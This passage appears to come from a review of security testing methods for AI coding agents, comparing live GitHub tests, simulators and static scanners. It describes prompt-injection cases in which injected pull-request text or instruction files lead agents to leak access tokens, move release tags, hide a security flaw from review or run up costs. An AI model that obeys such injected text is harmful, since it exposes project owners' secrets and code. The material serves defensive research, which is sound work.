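Many of the tests described so far replaced part of the system with an imitation, such as a mock shell or a prepared conversation, and static analysis doesn't run the system at all. Both methods are cheaper and safer than attacking a working deployment, but the few studies that directly compared their results with what an agent does with real tools and credentials often found a poor match.

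### Live tests with GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues released GitInject in June 2026 and have since revised their study. GitInject tests agentic workflows on GitHub itself. In each run, it does the following:

1. It creates a temporary public repository and adds the workflow, some source files and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It places the injected text in a pull request, an issue or a file.
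3. It triggers the workflow through an ordinary GitHub event and waits for it to finish.
4. It checks the result, for example by looking for an access token in the comments.
5. It deletes the repository.

For most attacks, a program checks the repository's state to determine whether the attack succeeded. A model judges only the attacks meant to make an AI reviewer overlook a flaw, and the researchers checked all of its reported verdicts by hand.

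The tests covered eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacker was an outsider who could open issues and pull requests, and no maintainer had to approve a run before it started. At least one severe attack worked against every provider's agent.

The researchers used the vendors' published workflows and changed only the trigger of Google's, so that the workflow could use the repository's secrets when an outsider opened a pull request. Google documents this option with a security warning. The results on stealing the key for Google's model therefore apply only to projects that have chosen this option.

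### Three simulators on the same attacks

To test whether simulation would have given the same results as the live system, the researchers adapted ten attack tasks to AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, a simulator in which a language model imitates the tools. Ten tasks, five models and two user requests make 100 combinations. They compared the 69 that all three simulators could represent and that had a matching live result, and called these attack channels. In the live system, 14 of these succeeded and 55 failed.

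| Simulator | Live successes it predicted | Live successes it missed | Live failures it predicted would succeed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed attacks because they lacked files and credentials that exist on a real runner, the machine on which GitHub runs a workflow. For example, GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto the runner also saves the job's access token there. In a simulator, a model could follow the injection and look for the token, but the token wasn't there, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it didn't enforce the restrictions of the real runner's sandbox, which hid some secrets from the agent's commands and blocked some network requests.

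InjecAgent and ToolEmu had higher overall agreement than AgentDojo only because most of the attacks failed. Both predicted failure for all 69 channels and were right for 55 of them (79.7 percent), a result possible without running any simulation. AgentDojo detected four of the attacks that worked, but its eight false alarms lowered its agreement by more than these detections raised it. When most attacks fail, overall agreement is a poor measure of whether a simulator can detect the ones that work.

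The comparison doesn't show how often simulators are wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately included six tasks, out of ten, that depended on something that exists only on a live runner. The simulators would report failure on those six whatever the model did. The 14 successes also came from a small set of tasks repeated across models, so AgentDojo's miss rate of 71 percent is very uncertain. Isbarov and colleagues stress that these simulators weren't designed to model GitHub's runners, and that adding the missing files and credentials would narrow the gap.

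A live test can also mislead if the tester uses the wrong account. A language model suggested an attack on a workflow in which Claude repairs failing tests. The attack placed injected text in a test's error message, which reached Claude through the log. When the researchers ran the attack from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they ran it from an outsider's copy of the repository, the workflow never started, because it first checks information that GitHub omits for such pull requests.

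Isbarov and colleagues cite this case as one that simulation would get wrong. But their comparison included two control tasks that they describe as faithfully represented in simulation, and one of those was the same kind of attack. Whether simulation matches reality for this attack depends on which account the live test uses.

### Leaving out the model or the harness

In the GitInject comparison, real models used imitation tools. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) instead tests a program that imitates the model, and the task is analysing security logs, not writing code. It compares the program, which was calibrated on earlier published results, with GPT-4o mini under 48 conditions.

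The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.22 to 0.47, depending on the task, where 1 would be a perfect match. For injections that directly told the model to override its instructions, the program predicted 92 percent success in one setting, but the actual rate was zero. Old results can therefore be a poor substitute for testing a model, even one as old as GPT-4o mini.

Testing a real model without its usual harness can also give misleading results. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and 91 malicious skills. It tested eight models with a minimal set of tools, and four of them also inside a full coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex CLI.

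| Model | Successful attacks with minimal tools | Successful attacks in a full coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 27 of 91 | 72 of 91 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 91 | 33 of 91 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43 of 91 | 64 of 91 (Codex CLI) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 of 91 | 54 of 91 (Codex CLI) |

Three of the four models carried out more attacks in the full agent than with minimal tools. One reason is that the full agents got further into the skills' instructions, so they reached the malicious part more often. This also gave Claude Sonnet more chances to refuse, and the number of attacks it blocked rose from 30 to 56. The increase for Claude Haiku is uncertain because 56 of its 91 runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

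Even the full-agent runs were partly simulated. AgentTrap handled file and network access itself, so the results reflect how the harness affects the model's choices but not how well the product's own sandbox works.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on a real server with live email and chat accounts that they controlled. Attack success rates ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 percent across five models. They argue that simulations may miss failures that depend on who sent a message or on what the agent has stored. They did not run the same attacks in a simulator, so their results cannot show how many such failures a simulation would miss.

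### The same text in two places

GitInject's paired trials kept the model and workflow the same and changed only where the injected text appeared. Isbarov and colleagues put the text either in a pull request's description or in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, that the pull request added. The harness loaded this file before any maintainer had accepted it.

Seven of the nine models followed at least one injected instruction file. Two attacks on each of these seven models give 14 comparisons. In ten of them, the text failed in the description but succeeded in the instruction file. In the other four, it succeeded in both.

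One of the attacks targeted the key for Google's model. With each of three Gemini models, the injected text failed in all five runs when it was in the description and succeeded in all five when it was in the instruction file. In another attack, the pull request contained a subtle flaw in a security check, and the instruction file directed the AI reviewer to leave that kind of code to another team. Claude did not report the flaw, though it did in a comparison run without the file.

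Four models followed both instruction-file attacks, but a review that tested only descriptions and issues would have recorded no stolen credentials or manipulated reviews for them. This is good evidence that the authority a harness gives a file can matter as much as the wording of the injection.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instruction-file attacks, which older models from the same companies had followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the study, followed both. Some models have clearly improved, but two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and a project can't assume its next model update will solve the problem.

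Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, found a similar effect in simulation. They used AgentDojo to test 13 models with identical text in either a tool's result or its description. Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, so the model that had looked safer now looked more vulnerable. If the two rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 39 reversals.

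In these tests, the more dangerous location for injected text depended on the model. Moving the text from tool results to tool descriptions raised the attack success rate from 8.8 to 74.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it from 54.9 to 6.8 percent for GPT-4.1. Most models' rates changed less than this. For the median model, testing only tool results gave a rate 1.4 percentage points below the higher of its two rates.

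Each model tended to be more vulnerable to injections in the same location, either tool results or tool descriptions, across tasks. When Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to predict the riskier location in a fourth, they were right 76.9 percent of the time. They also found that prompt-based defences, such as repeating the user's request, worked much better for tool results than for tool descriptions. Testing such a defence in one location could therefore give false confidence about the other.

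Results from one live platform may not hold on another. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of their Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The instruction-file versions succeeded in all five runs on every platform. An attempt to steal a token through the pull request's description failed every time on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded every time on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives descriptions the same authority as instruction files, but did not examine the agent to confirm this.

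### What five runs can show

GitInject ran each attack five times per model. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, no successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4 percent, and five successes are compatible with a rate as low as 56.6 percent. An attack that succeeds 43.4 percent of the time would fail five times in a row about 6 percent of the time.

Ruling out smaller risks takes many more runs. By the same method, a tester would need 73 runs without a successful attack to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 5 percent.

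The GitHub results are somewhat more reassuring taken together than individually. With a given model, every attack either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. If many attacks had true success rates near 40 percent, some would almost certainly have produced mixed results. A few could still have such a rate, and a reviewer can't tell which.

To check whether the exact wording mattered, the researchers also rewrote two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways each and ran every version once. All 20 versions succeeded in the instruction file and failed in the pull request's description. The difference is therefore less likely to have come from an unusual phrase, at least for this model and workflow.

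### Retesting after a fix

A live test can also check a repair, because the tester can rerun the same attacks and see which still work. Isbarov and colleagues retested nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding missing tests or outdated documentation, to see whether and how much each repair impaired normal reviewing.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks that still worked |
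|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Stop saving the access token on the runner | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of these changes (the recommended combination) | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The recommended combination, plus the rule on authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
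| Let the agent give advice but not merge changes | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The first change takes one line of configuration and affected no ordinary task, so the researchers recommend it for every project that uses GitHub's standard checkout step. Restricting tools made one task fail, a review that needed a shell.

Two attacks survived the recommended combination. In one, the pull request's description persuades the reviewer to approve a flawed change. The other makes the agent process a huge description and write a very long answer, which cost the project's owner about $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7. Restricting tools doesn't stop either attack, because both only need the agent to read and write text.

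The numbers also depend on which attacks the researchers included and what they counted as success. The rule on authors stopped all nine attacks because every attacker in the test was an outsider. It would not help against a hostile instruction file that a maintainer had already merged, and it would end automated reviews for outside contributors. An agent that cannot merge changes can do less damage, but the last row understates this benefit because none of the nine attacks had an unauthorised merge as its goal.

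Removing Markdown files is also a narrow repair. Google's Gemini CLI loads commands from another type of file as well, which the researchers did not test, and vendors keep adding new ways to configure their agents. A project that removes a fixed list of files would have to review the list with each agent update. The retest reused known attacks, so it doesn't show how well the repaired workflow would resist an attacker who adapts to the repairs.

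### Code that passes static analysis

The question for static analysis is whether code with no findings is safe to run. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 samples of ordinary Python code. Neither scanner reported anything in 654 of them.

A language model then looked for flaws in those 654 samples and reported 394 possible flaws in 235 of them. An agent built on the same model wrote exploits for these possible flaws and ran them in isolated containers. It confirmed flaws in 83 samples and partly confirmed them in 12 more. These 95 samples are 14.5 percent of the 654 that had passed static analysis.

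The true share could be higher. The researchers did not test the other 419 samples because the model proposed no flaws in them. The containers also had no network access, which ruled out some attacks.

It could also be lower, because the same model both proposed the flaws and judged the evidence for them, and no human expert checked its verdicts. In two categories of weak random-number generation, for example, the model confirmed all 29 of its own proposals. Confirming such a flaw often takes little more than showing that the program uses an ordinary random-number generator, which the model could already see from the code.

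This is only indirect evidence about coding agents. The samples were ordinary programs, with no model choosing which tools to call, and many of the confirmed flaws involved weak random numbers or excessive use of memory and computing time. These results do not show whether text from an untrusted source could steer an agent. Pourleyli and colleagues also note that their samples did not come from people working interactively with coding assistants.

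The samples were also more likely than everyday code to contain flaws. About 80 percent of the proposed flaws came from RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, the only manually curated dataset of the three, execution confirmed 2 of 37 proposed flaws. The finding that static analysis misses some exploitable flaws probably applies to agents too, but the 14.5 percent figure does not.

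Even so, static analysis is a fast first step. The two scanners flagged 701 samples in 77 seconds, while the later stages took almost 29 hours.

Static analysis can also report paths that never work in practice, and TaintAWI's manual confirmation did not rule this out. The attack through the test log shows that a path can look complete in the workflow file even though outsiders cannot use it.

### Several kinds of review on the same targets

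Four studies from 2026 apply more than one kind of review to the same targets, but none is a full comparison for coding agents. One covers various kinds of agents written in Python, two cover skills and one covers MCP servers. None measures how well a team's threat model would have found the same flaws.

In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) studied whole agents. They planted hidden data leaks in 14 versions of real agents, then scored how fully each method reconstructed the leaks, including the secret, the exit point and the sequence of steps between them. A perfect score was 1.

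| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary static analysers (Semgrep, and Pysa in two configurations) | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| A language model reading the code | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| ACaM, which combines static analysis with a language model | 0.98 |

The ordinary analysers did poorly because they could not adequately represent a model that chooses which tool to call. Language models usually identified the secret and where it leaked out, but got the full sequence of steps wrong or incomplete 40 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for ACaM. The researchers designed both the tool and the planted leaks, so the result may overstate ACaM's performance. However, the comparison favoured the language models in one respect, because it counted only the best of three prompting methods for each agent.

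Santra and colleagues also ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents and reported 1,920 vulnerable paths. They confirmed by hand that the 123 most serious existed in the code, and used a language model to check the rest. They built exploits for ten paths, and all ten worked on local copies of the agents. Two of the exploits ran the attacker's code when the agent loaded a tampered file at startup, before the model made any decision.

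The researchers chose which of ACaM's reported paths to exploit, so their ten successes out of ten don't show how often such paths are exploitable. Indirect prompt injection accounted for 1,692 of the 1,920 paths but only two of the ten exploits. The tests also used a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunter attempts, but all ten exploits eventually worked against it with subtler wording. The researchers did not test stronger models.

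Zhuang and colleagues scanned their 91 malicious skills before running them. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware, flagged none. Two rule-based scanners flagged 26 and 31, and two published scanners that also use a language model flagged 44 and 50. The researchers' own model-based reviewer flagged 80, along with 2 of 50 harmless skills.

These scans test whether a method recognises a malicious skill, while the runs test whether an agent carries out the attack. An agent may refuse to follow a skill that every scanner missed, or follow one that a scanner would have caught, so the totals alone don't show how often the scans and the runs agreed.

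Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared scanners with SkillSentry, a method that runs each skill. SkillSentry first looks for suspicious behaviour in the skill's code, then creates a situation that might trigger it. It runs the same task with and without the skill, and reports a problem only if the skill causes an effect that its advertised purpose doesn't require.

On one set of skills, SkillSentry detected 96 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the harmless ones. Cisco's language-model scanner detected 97 percent of the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 54 percent of the harmless ones. Running the skills therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. On another set, a different scanner did slightly better overall than SkillSentry. A language model simulates SkillSentry's test environment, so SkillSentry could miss attacks that depend on details of a real machine,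 as the simulators in the GitInject study did.

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, compared three methods on 260 MCP servers, half of them with known vulnerabilities.

| Method | Vulnerable servers missed | Safe servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the running server without guidance from its code | 83 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Reviewing tool descriptions and configuration | 95 of 130 | 32 of 130 |
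| VIPER-MCP: static analysis, then exploits to confirm each finding | 10 of 130 | 0 of 130 |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had originally discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If all ten of its misses were among the other 63, it missed 16 percent of those, which is still a much smaller share than either of the other methods missed across all 130.

The results also show that running a server isn't enough unless the tester knows where to look. The unguided tests often failed to reach the vulnerable code, and their reports listed ordinary features, such as file access, as signs of an attack. The choice of model to write the tests also matters. Sun and colleagues triggered almost no vulnerabilities with Claude Haiku 4.5 because it refused to write the test prompts. A reviewer could easily mistake such refusals for evidence that a server is safe.

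Sometimes the software won't run. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) tried 100 popular MCP projects and could get a list of tools from only 35 by running them. Others failed to build, start or respond in time, sometimes because they needed credentials. For 36 projects, the tool information came from the source code instead.
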